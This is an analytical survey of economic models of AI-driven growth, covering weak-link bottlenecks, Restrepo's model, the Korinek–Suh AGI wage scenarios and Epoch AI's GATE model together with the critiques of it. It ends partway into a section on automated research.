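*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to differing views of weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit total output. Economists regard them as a serious constraint. Optimists reply that AI differs from earlier machines. A combine harvester only harvests grain, so automating other tasks required other inventions, whereas an AI system that learns one task can often apply what it has learned to others.

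Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) develops this argument against Jones and Tonetti. Their industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer require people, and energy becomes more likely to limit growth.

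The two simulations support part of this. With the same σ, faster-improving machines bring the explosion forward from the next century to before 2060, so the pace of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity. The 2030 date has much weaker support. It relies on a few demonstrations of robot dexterity and on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

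AI may also have no single elasticity of substitution with labor. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where training a system costs the same however much a firm uses it, so large firms gain the most from automating. The model projects that 23 percent of firms, with 60 percent of employment, will have automated by 2035. Over that period, the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, and labor's share of income falls and then recovers. An estimate from the early years of adoption would therefore overstate how well AI substitutes for workers later.

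Bottlenecks inside research raise a related problem. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues that still allows runaway growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Whether the last bottlenecks disappear

Restrepo (2025) gives the strictest definition of a bottleneck in *We Won't be Missed*. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. He suggests energy production, logistics and scientific research as examples. All other work is "supplementary", and he thinks this may include hospitality, live performance and crafts. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

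Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that a finite amount of computing power can do any job, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He shows that machines eventually do all bottleneck work. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, everything else would become plentiful as computing power grew, and an extra hour of the human work would become more and more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the computing power needed to replace it, however much that took, and firms would automate the work.

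Output then takes a simple form:

output = A × (computing power + the computing power that human work saves)

where A is a constant. People still add to output, but they no longer limit it, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power. AI research would add to that growth.

In the CES formula with σ below 1, every task limits output, including professional sports, which Jones and Tonetti name as a possible permanent weak link. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, sports could remain a human task forever without slowing the rest of the economy, because people would not pay ever-rising amounts for them. That argument is less convincing for rewiring buildings.

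He also gives no date for his result. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power. Even if capacity doubled every year, reaching that level would take 16 to 23 years, although AI may need less computing power than a brain for many tasks.

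Restrepo accounts for physical work by counting the energy that runs machines as part of computing power. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that Restrepo overlooks a large difference in cost between automating physical and mental tasks. According to Moravec's paradox, things people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, are often very hard for machines, while mathematics and chess are easier. If even one essential physical task can never be automated, Restrepo's argument fails and people keep a lasting share of income.

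Bara proves this for σ = 1, where the limit on growth is mild. If cognitive and physical work each receive half of all spending and the physical workforce neither grows nor improves, output still grows at half the rate of computing power. With σ below 1, the same physical work would eventually stop output from growing unless people became better at it.

If physical work can be automated but requires much more computing power than cognitive work, full automation is delayed. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and the supply of computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines can do all of the cognitive work after about 12 years and all of the physical work after about 92. The inputs are rough guesses, and the delay depends heavily on how fast the supply of computing power grows. If it doubled every year, machines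 could do all of the physical work after about 27 years.

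## From an AGI date to a path of output: the scenarios of Korinek and Suh

Restrepo shows where an economy ends up once machines can do every job, but he gives no date. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume a year in which machines become able to do all human work, then calculate how output and wages develop before and after it.

### Korinek's scenarios of 2023

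Korinek (2023) had already presented the idea to policymakers in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, which builds on two views of the human brain. In the first, there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, so workers can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. In the second, the brain is a computer of finite power, so there is a most complex task that humans can do, and machines will eventually be able to do it.

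Korinek derived three scenarios from this: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. Both timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent and urged governments to test their tax systems and safety nets against all three.

The article's charts came from an early draft of Korinek's model with Suh. In the 2024 paper, Korinek and Suh represented the two views of the brain as two shapes of a statistical distribution. They also added a fourth scenario and worked out the conditions under which wages rise or collapse.

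### A threshold that moves through the tasks

Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech and reading students' faces. New jobs only recombine these small tasks. A prompt engineer drafts, reads and evaluates text, all of which people did long before generative AI. The list of tasks therefore never grows, so workers can't escape automation by moving to new tasks.

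The tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain threshold of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises by a constant percentage g each year, as computing power has done.

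The automation share in this model, Φ, is the fraction of tasks below the threshold. Its path over time depends on g and on the distribution of tasks. If the distribution has an endless tail of ever more complex tasks (a Pareto distribution), machines take over a constant fraction, λ × g, of the remaining human tasks each year, where λ measures how quickly the tail thins out. People always have some tasks left, so AGI never arrives.

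If there is a most complex task, machines reach it in some year T. In the simulations, machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks at the start and take over the rest at an even pace:

share of tasks left to people in year t = 0.392 × (1 − t/T)

Machines take over about 2% of all tasks each year if T is 20 years, and nearly 8% if T is five years.

The growth rate of computing power does not appear in this formula. Korinek and Suh place the most complex task where the threshold will be in year T, so if computing power grew faster, they would just place that task further out. The model therefore cannot help predict when AGI will arrive. It also doesn't use the measured trends in computing power that motivate it, because even in the business-as-usual scenario only the product λ × g matters, and they choose that product to fit past growth.

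### Four simulated economies

The four simulations start from the same economy. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, and capital depreciates by 10 percent a year. There are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and a unit of capital does as much as a worker in any task that machines can do. Under full automation, each unit of capital produces A = 0.5 units of output a year. Labor's share of income starts at 66 percent.

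In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take on 1 percent of the tasks that humans still do each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages and capital income rise at almost the same rate. The long-run growth rate is λg/(1−σ), the same expression that Jones and Tonetti use to link past automation to productivity growth.

In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first. From about year 14, labor's share of income falls rapidly, and wages collapse before machines can do the last task. With these parameters, a worker earns 1.40 units of output a year at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, or 64 percent less. Wages then stay at 0.50 while output grows by 18 percent a year.

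In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same process takes five years. Wages collapse after about three years, and output growth accelerates sooner but ends up at the same 18 percent.

The fourth scenario is a "bout of automation", in which machines quickly take over a large group of tasks, such as office work, but some harder tasks always remain. Wages collapse much as in the aggressive scenario. But investment continues, and machines eventually become so plentiful that human labor is again scarce relative to them, so wages start to recover around year nine.

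The 18 percent comes from a short formula:

growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is depreciation, and η measures how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. The formula includes neither the date of AGI nor σ. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent.

The 18 percent growth rate also depends on households saving 56 percent of output, which they do because capital earns 40 percent a year net of depreciation. If they saved 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year. Other models of AGI produce much smaller accelerations. In a simulation by the research institute RAND of an economy with AGI-like agents from 2025 to 2045, growth rose by about 3.8 percentage points.

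### The race between automation and capital

It may seem odd that wages collapse while people still have tasks to themselves, since scarce human work was what limited output in the previous section. The explanation is that machines are scarce too. When machines take over a task, output rises, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, and the existing machines have to cover more of them. Eventually, another worker in the human-only tasks adds no more than another machine would elsewhere. Some workers then go back to tasks that machines can do, and they have to accept what a machine would earn. With K units of capital and L workers, this happens when

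Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

At 4.6 units of capital per worker, this point comes when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. It does not depend on σ, but σ affects how suddenly wages fall. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent of them.

More investment delays the collapse in wages. With unlimited capital, wages would rise without limit as the human share of tasks shrank, following the previous section's ceiling for an economy in which displaced workers can move. With no new capital, wages in the simulated economy would peak when machines did 58 percent of tasks. The simulations start at 61 percent, so wages can rise only if investment outweighs the effect of further automation.

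Korinek and Suh prove that actual wages must lie between the path with no new capital and the path on which investment adjusts instantly. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the lower limit is about a third of the starting wage and the upper limit is nearly ten times it. Once machines can do everything, both limits drop to 0.50, however much households save.

If some tasks always remain that only humans can do, the outcome depends on how fast automation advances. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to their own parameters.

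| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9 percent, the pace of automation limits growth, and wages keep up with output. Above 9 percent, the supply of capital is the limit, and workers fall behind. (The March 2024 draft has labor's share of income approaching 100 percent in the range between 9 and 18 percent. This must be a slip, since wages that grow more slowly than output push the share toward zero.)

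The table shows that output can grow by 18 percent a year without AGI ever arriving, and that workers can benefit greatly from this growth. But both outcomes require automation far faster than the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for the period since 1950. In the abstract of the NBER version, Korinek and Suh make lasting wage growth depend on sufficiently slow automation, whereas the March draft referred to a sufficiently thick tail. The two conditions are equivalent because only λ × g matters.

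A government that cared only about wage growth would limit automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, this limit would begin to slow automation in year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything that full automation would have added. Societies might also slow automation for other reasons, by reserving for people what Korinek calls "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges.

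A shortage of chips could also make wages fall and then recover. Suppose a sudden advance lets AI do a large group of tasks before anyone has built the computers to run it. The first computers earn as much as the workers they replace, and wages fall as more computers come into use. Once no workers are left in those tasks, wages start to rise again, while the return on computers falls toward the return on other capital.

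Later models support the possibility of falling or stagnant wages, but they differ on when this happens. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) also uses an automation threshold, and output rises as the threshold moves, even where wages collapse. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result when tasks are complements. Machines in this model improve by accumulating data, but the economy shifts toward work that generates little data, such as the work people do. Wages then stagnate in the long run, even if capital keeps accumulating.

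### Scarce resources and automated research

The four main simulations leave out natural resources and hold technology fixed apart from automation. Changing either assumption can reverse the result for wages.

Korinek and Suh first add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. Even at the business-as-usual pace of automation, wages now peak after about ten years, and by year 25 they have fallen to what machines earn. Growth eventually stops because each new machine has less of the resource to work with. This happens however thick the tail of human tasks is, as long as machines' share of tasks approaches 100 percent.

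The simulation, however, leaves out the improvements in resource efficiency that accompanied rising wages during the past century. It also sets the share for resources at 10 percent, which is at least twice the current share.

Automated research works in the opposite direction. Suppose machines do a fraction Γ of research tasks, and that θ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries. Output then becomes infinite in finite time once

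Γ / ((1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)) > 1

If machines do half of all research and discoveries become much harder as knowledge grows (1 − θ = 3), the explosion starts when machines do more than 83 percent of production tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, it starts shortly after year ten. Wages also explode, because better technology raises what a worker can produce even if she earns no more than a machine.

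The proof sets σ to 1 and ignores depreciation, so the bottlenecks described in the previous section have little effect. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually hold back both production and research, but they did not build a model that combines the two.

### What the date decides

An earlier AGI date moves the takeoff forward without making it any faster. The effect on the level of output is still large. If growth is 2 percent before the takeoff and 18 percent after it, each year by which the takeoff comes sooner makes the economy about 16 percent larger in every later year. A takeoff 15 years sooner makes it about nine times as large. (In the simulations growth changes more gradually, so these are rough figures.)

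Whether workers recover depends on the tail of the distribution, that is, on how complex the hardest human tasks are, which nobody has measured. For the first few years, wages and output would look much the same in the aggressive AGI scenario and the bout of automation. The two differ only in whether people still have tasks left afterwards, and a better forecast of when AI will master most office work would not resolve that uncertainty.

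### Uneven machines

Real AI systems advance unevenly across different abilities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. These systems did very well in mathematics, reading and writing, but poorly in long-term memory and speed.

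The threshold allows for some of this unevenness. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how hard they are for machines, so AI can solve difficult equations before it can fold laundry. Their formula for output also gives every task the same weight, so only the share of tasks that machines can do matters, regardless of which tasks they learn first.

The more serious problem is that the model assumes people and machines can pass work back and forth without creating extra work. If an AI drafts a contract but forgets the client's history, the lawyer has to supply the history and check the draft, so she saves less time than the AI's share of the small tasks would suggest. If long-term memory is part of nearly every job, a system without it could have most other human abilities and still be unable to take over most work. What AI can do also depends on training data and robot hardware, which need not improve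 at the same rate as computing power.

Hinton's guess was about intellectual tasks, but the simulations also apply it to physical work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, thinks that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years, although he expects them soon after AGI. By his own estimate, the aggressive scenario automates physical work too early. If AGI did arrive in five years, the economy would look more like the bout-of-automation scenario until the robots came. In Bara's example, that period lasts about 80 years.

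The model also assumes that firms use machines as soon as doing so is profitable. Korinek lists reasons they might be slower, including the time it takes to build the machines, know-how that nobody has written down, customers' distrust, and laws that require a human doctor or judge.

### The dates in 2026

Counted from May 2023, Hinton's range puts AGI between 2028 and 2043. Many forecasts have since moved toward the near end. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast for the first general AI system on the prediction website Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. The forecasting group AI Futures Project revised its timelines in 2026, partly because its forecasters now think the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months rather than five and a half.

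Automating all work would take more than the AI systems these forecasts describe. In a large 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues also cite, computer scientists gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every cognitive and physical task by 2047, four years after the end of Hinton's range.

If the aggressive scenario began in May 2023, wages should have started to collapse around the middle of 2026. The professional forecasters whom the Philadelphia Fed surveyed that summer still expected ordinary growth and unemployment of little more than 4 percent. This counts against a five-year timeline for automating all work, but it does not show that the model is wrong about what would happen if machines could do all work. If the scenario began in 2026 instead, it would reach full automation in 2031, a year before the Metaculus date.

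Korinek's view has also changed. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) argued that AI could soon outperform people at all cognitive tasks. He described a machine economy that grows at a rate set by how quickly machines can reproduce themselves, alongside a human economy whose bottleneck is the "human touch". The 2024 model has only one final good, so an 18 percent rise in output is an 18 percent rise in everything people consume. With two economies, machine output could grow that fast while the supply of human care, teaching or performance barely changed.

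## Linking chips, automation and GDP: the GATE model

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which the research institute Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates the year in which machines can do all human work, whereas Korinek and Suh choose that year themselves. The user enters how much computing full automation requires, and the model calculates how fast the world would build it. In the model, spending on chips and research produces computing power, which automates work, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). The model treats the world as one economy, which starts in 2025 with output of $110 trillion a year, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of capital.

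Anyone can change the GATE model's inputs on a website. In its user guide, Epoch AI says the results depend on those inputs and are not its own forecasts. It considers the general patterns much more reliable than the numbers.

### From money to effective compute

The model measures computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers. Effective compute also counts improvements in software:

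C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which is 1 in 2025. S doubles when better algorithms achieve the same result with half as many operations. Studies that Erdil and colleagues cite find that a doubling takes 8 to 16 months.

Spending on more chips, better chip designs or better software can raise effective compute. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while a better design helps only the chips people buy afterwards. In 2025, a dollar's worth of chips performs 10^18 operations a year, chip performance per dollar is improving by 27.5 percent a year, and software efficiency is improving by 70 percent a year.

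Research spending R determines how fast software improves:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

The constant θ makes the equation match the starting rate. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent. With φ at 0.32, every doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 20 percent. The equation is a semi-endogenous growth model, applied to software instead of the whole economy. Chip design follows the same kind of equation, but past progress slows it much less.

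Both kinds of progress also slow as they approach a ceiling. For chips the ceiling is 100,000 times the 2025 level, based on estimates of the physical limits of current chip technology. For software it is 10,000 times, which is mostly guesswork. (Another passage in the paper gives 100,000.)

Buying chips quickly is very expensive in the model, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. Adding half the existing stock in one year costs nearly four times the normal price, and adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times. Once expansion is that rapid, spending a hundred times as much buys only about three times as many chips. The stock also loses 30 percent of its capacity each year as chips fail.

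### From compute to tasks and digital workers

Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI can do every task after training with 10^36.5 effective operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25. The requirement comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The requirement is extremely uncertain, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41.

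An AI system can partly make up for less training by using more compute when it runs, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. In the model, a hundredfold increase in running compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, and running compute can rise by a factor of up to 100,000. A system can therefore do tasks that would otherwise require about 316 times its training compute. A training run of 10^34 would be enough to do every task, although the hardest tasks would need 100,000 times as much compute to run as they would with full training.

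The automation share in GATE is the fraction of labor tasks that AI can do. It starts at 10 percent and stays there until the system's reach E passes a threshold E_start. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of E:

automation share = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log E − log E_start) / (log E_full − log E_start)

By default, E_start is about 10^30.6 and E_full is 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15 percent of tasks. Davidson called the distance between these two points the FLOP gap in an earlier model of AI takeoff. Erdil and colleagues set the gap at 55 percent of the distance from the largest training run of 2025 to full automation, and admit that they have only weak evidence for this.

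The starting share of 10 percent is also loosely grounded. Erdil and colleagues chose it partly because it matches what the world spent on computing in the 2000s, about 0.1 percent of output. It is not comparable with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in American business in 2023, because that estimate counts every kind of machine.

Running compute determines how many digital workers there are:

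digital workers on a task = running compute used for the task / compute needed to match one person

A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, which is about 30 times one estimate of the human brain's computation. At 2025 prices, the chips for one digital worker cost about $1 million for the hardest task and about $30 for a medium one. The compute available for AI in 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could run 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks or about 300 million on medium ones, if AI systems with enough training existed. Automation therefore makes labor almost free for roughly the easier half of tasks, and the main obstacle there is training.

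### From digital workers to output

Output depends on labor T and ordinary capital K:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Users can add land or natural resources, but the default leaves them out. Labor combines the work done on all tasks:

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the number of people, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The formula is the CES function from the task model with ρ in place of (σ−1)/σ, so the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). The default ρ of −0.65 gives a σ of about 0.6.

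The default σ is twice the value Jones and Tonetti chose. Erdil and colleagues took it from a study that put the economy-wide elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of this kind as upper limits for σ, so the default probably understates the bottlenecks.

GATE holds total factor productivity (TFP), the A in the formula, constant, so it leaves out the ordinary technological progress behind most growth today. It also doesn't let AI improve technology, except for chips and AI software. Without further automation, the simulated economy would eventually grow only as fast as its workforce, at 0.25 percent a year. Once AI can do every task, the economy can expand its labor by building more chips, and the growth rate tends to level off instead of continuing to rise.

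### A planner with perfect foresight

GATE has no companies or investors. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. She also divides compute between training and running. Her aim is to maximize people's well-being over time, where the well-being from consumption c is

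(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

With η at 1.45, extra consumption adds less and less well-being as people get richer. The planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year. A computer finds the planner's best plan by starting with a guess and improving it step by step. The calculation covers 160 years to produce results for the first 80.

In the default version, the planner is certain that full automation is possible and knows exactly how much compute it will take. The planner also counts everyone's gains, whereas an AI company would count only its own revenue. Both assumptions make early investment much more attractive than it would be to a real investor, so the planner invests heavily in chips well before they produce much output.

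### The default results

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, begins when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. They had expected AI to bring explosive growth, but not such large effects so long before full automation.

The ceiling formula for the case where displaced workers can move helps explain this. If automation rises from 10 to 30 percent of tasks and digital workers are practically free, GATE's settings allow output to rise by about 50 percent without any additional ordinary capital. That is growth of 23 percent a year if it happens over two years, but only 2 percent a year over twenty. The high growth rates therefore depend as much on how fast automation happens as on how much work AI can do.

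Epoch AI's launch post for the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a wider range, with growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year. In the model, even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

### Changing the compute requirement

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried to make the model produce slow growth and failed. In their 2025 podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they raise the compute requirement to the maximum of 10^41, about 30,000 times the default. This delays full automation until the second half of the century, but the world economy in the model still grows by 10 percent a year around 2030.

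This is largely because the FLOP gap is defined as a fraction of the distance to full automation, so raising the requirement mostly lengthens the period of automation and delays its start much less. The table applies the default fraction of 55 percent to three requirements.

| Compute for full automation | Compute at which new automation starts | Tasks automated per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
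| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 22% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 15% |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 11% |

Making the requirement for full automation 30,000 times as high raises the starting threshold only about a hundredfold. The planner can make up that difference within a few years, so growth begins early whichever requirement the user chooses.

Fradkin also reduced the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent, which by the formula raises the starting threshold about fortyfold, so automation starts later and then proceeds faster. The surge in growth moved by only one year, from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that so much depends on a number no one has a clue about, though the small shift suggests that the timing of the surge may not depend much on it.

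### Changing the substitution parameter

Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent a massive acceleration within the first five years. In the default version, displaced workers move instantly to tasks that AI cannot do. To show how much this matters, the table gives the highest level of output, relative to the start, when automation rises from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent of tasks, assuming that digital workers are free and ordinary capital is fixed. The values for ρ span GATE's permitted range.

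| ρ | σ | 30% automated, workers move | 30% automated, workers stay | 50% automated, workers move | 50% automated, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 1.08 |

If workers can move between tasks, output can rise by about 20 percent as automation reaches 30 percent of tasks, even under the strictest setting. If that took two years, growth would average 10 percent a year. Almost all of the gain comes from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. If they don't move, the gain shrinks to 3 percent. Without that movement, automating half of all tasks would raise output by less than a fifth at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3.

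The claim that bottlenecks matter little is much weaker if people cannot change jobs quickly. In the world economy that GATE models, hundreds of millions of people would have to retrain within a few years.

### Three optional frictions

GATE has three optional settings that slow automation or growth. Potlogea and Ho turned on all of them at once.

The first setting accounts for an AI company capturing only part of the benefit of its research, because others can copy its ideas. The planner therefore treats each dollar of research as worth only ten cents. This makes little difference, partly because research spending has a weak effect on progress. With λ at 0.14, a tenth of the spending still produces progress at 72 percent of the original speed.

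Uncertainty has a larger effect. The planner now thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and she learns the truth only when automation reaches that point, so spending heavily in advance is risky.

The last friction prevents workers from switching tasks. If AI takes over driving, for example, the displaced drivers add nothing to the tasks that remain.

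Together, the three frictions reduce growth to 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century, but across the whole world. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

This is a serious test of the model, but it leaves σ at 0.6. The previous table suggests that keeping workers in place would reduce growth much more at a σ of 0.3. The three frictions also don't delay the use of AI once it is capable. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would force the model to produce the growth rate its makers find plausible. That is a fair concern, although leaving a bottleneck out also affects the projected growth rate.

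### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent that year at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that even the average miner and cleaner in poor countries would have to produce over 20 percent more.

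The surge comes so soon because of the model's starting values. In 2025 the compute available for AI is about 200 times what the largest training run used. A planner who devoted all of it to training for one year would bring AI close to the threshold for new automation. No real company or government could take over the world's AI chips to train a single system. Benzell suggests dividing the training figures by five, because about five leading companies train similar systems separately.

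The early surge comes not only from the planner but also from the assumptions that a modest increase in compute is enough to start automating the economy and that the economy uses each new ability at once. Erdil and colleagues cite trends that would raise training compute 100,000-fold in a decade and software efficiency about 2.5-fold a year, which together multiply effective training compute by eight each year. If neither trend slowed, new automation would begin in the second half of 2027 and AI would be able to do every task in 2034.

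### Investment of $25 trillion in 2025

The planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output (20 percent in the launch post). Actual spending on AI computing was about $200 billion in 2024. Epoch AI itself describes the model's result as unrealistic.

GATE's planner accepts very high chip prices to reach full automation sooner. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of their work, getting there a little sooner would justify an enormous investment.

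Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons why real investors spend so much less than those in the model. Investors may expect to capture only a small part of the benefits, but adding the research friction barely changes the model's spending in 2025. Adding uncertainty reduces it to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far more than investors actually spend. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work. They may dislike unknown odds, be biased toward expecting normal times, or tend to copy others. Finally, the model may be wrong in a way that investors can see.

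Potlogea and Ho are unsure which explanation matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they note that harm from AI counts against this. The evidence is weak because the result assumes that success is certain, that a planner collects every benefit and that AI needs no robots. An investor who rejects any of these assumptions has good reason to spend less.

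The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, doubts that there is too little AI research. AI companies ignore many of the benefits they create for others, but they also ignore some of the dangers, such as biological weapons and political instability. Slower development could therefore be better for society. GATE cannot settle this because its planner's objective includes only consumption.

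### Why some economists find it too fast

GATE's biggest omission is probably robots. Its digital workers are perfect substitutes for people at every task, including mining and cleaning, and need nothing but chips. Benzell argues that full automation would require replacing much of today's equipment with a different kind of capital. Fradkin compares this to electric cars, which have so far replaced only part of the existing fleet. Adding robots would make digital workers more expensive and make growth depend on how fast factories can build machines.

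GATE also assumes immediate adoption. Firms have to reorganize their work before a new technology raises output, and Fradkin notes that this often takes years. In the meantime, growth could stay ordinary even if AI were able to do 30 percent of tasks.

Golub praises the distinction between chips and software, and the serious treatment of bottlenecks. His only real disagreement is with treating digital workers as labor that the economy accumulates. He thinks the economy instead accumulates algorithms, software and specialized equipment, which can run such workers as needed. He also considers the fixed ρ a significant limitation. An AI system that does routine work today can make an experienced colleague more valuable, while a better one may supervise or replace her, and a single value of ρ cannot describe both situations. Benzell adds that the model uses the same elasticity for every pair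 of tasks, so hedge trimming and bus driving are as hard to substitute for each other as any other two. He thinks a minority of tasks that are hard to substitute will hold back the economy, even if most are easy to substitute.

Compute may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge leaving out training data, which could become scarce, especially for physical work. They also cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 actual operations. With software at its ceiling of 10,000 times the 2025 level, full automation in GATE would need about 10^30 operations, within that range.

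Epoch AI had not fixed these problems as of December 2026. Its documentation still described the same three-part structure, with total factor productivity held constant and a more realistic treatment of it left for future versions.

### Why some AI researchers find it too slow

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the opposite criticism. He finds even the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the outcome he considers median. In his view, GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people, because more compute only gives the planner more digital workers, who can do nothing that a large enough team of people could not. He also asks whether very capable AI could build chip factories faster or find a way around them. Greenblatt spent about three hours on his review and was unsure whether different settings could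 meet some of his objections.

The difference matters most for software. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve their own algorithms so quickly that capabilities rise many times over without more chips or a larger economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that this cannot realistically happen in GATE, where software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent.

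The reason is that the equation for software research has only money and past progress as inputs, and doesn't distinguish between a dollar that pays a human researcher and one that runs thousands of AI researchers. Software efficiency initially grows by 70 percent a year on $5 billion of research. To make it grow tenfold in a year, the planner would have to raise spending about 5,000-fold, to some $25 trillion, and even more once earlier gains made further progress harder. If AI can do the research itself, the same amount of research could become much cheaper as the software improves, which would create a feedback loop that GATE leaves out.

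## What happens when AI automates research

GATE leaves out the feedback loop in which AI makes AI research cheaper. That loop could speed up progress a little or without limit, depending on whether better software adds research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### The production function for ideas

Economists describe research much as they describe a factory, with effort going in and ideas coming out:

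growth rate of A = ν × R^λ × A^(−β)

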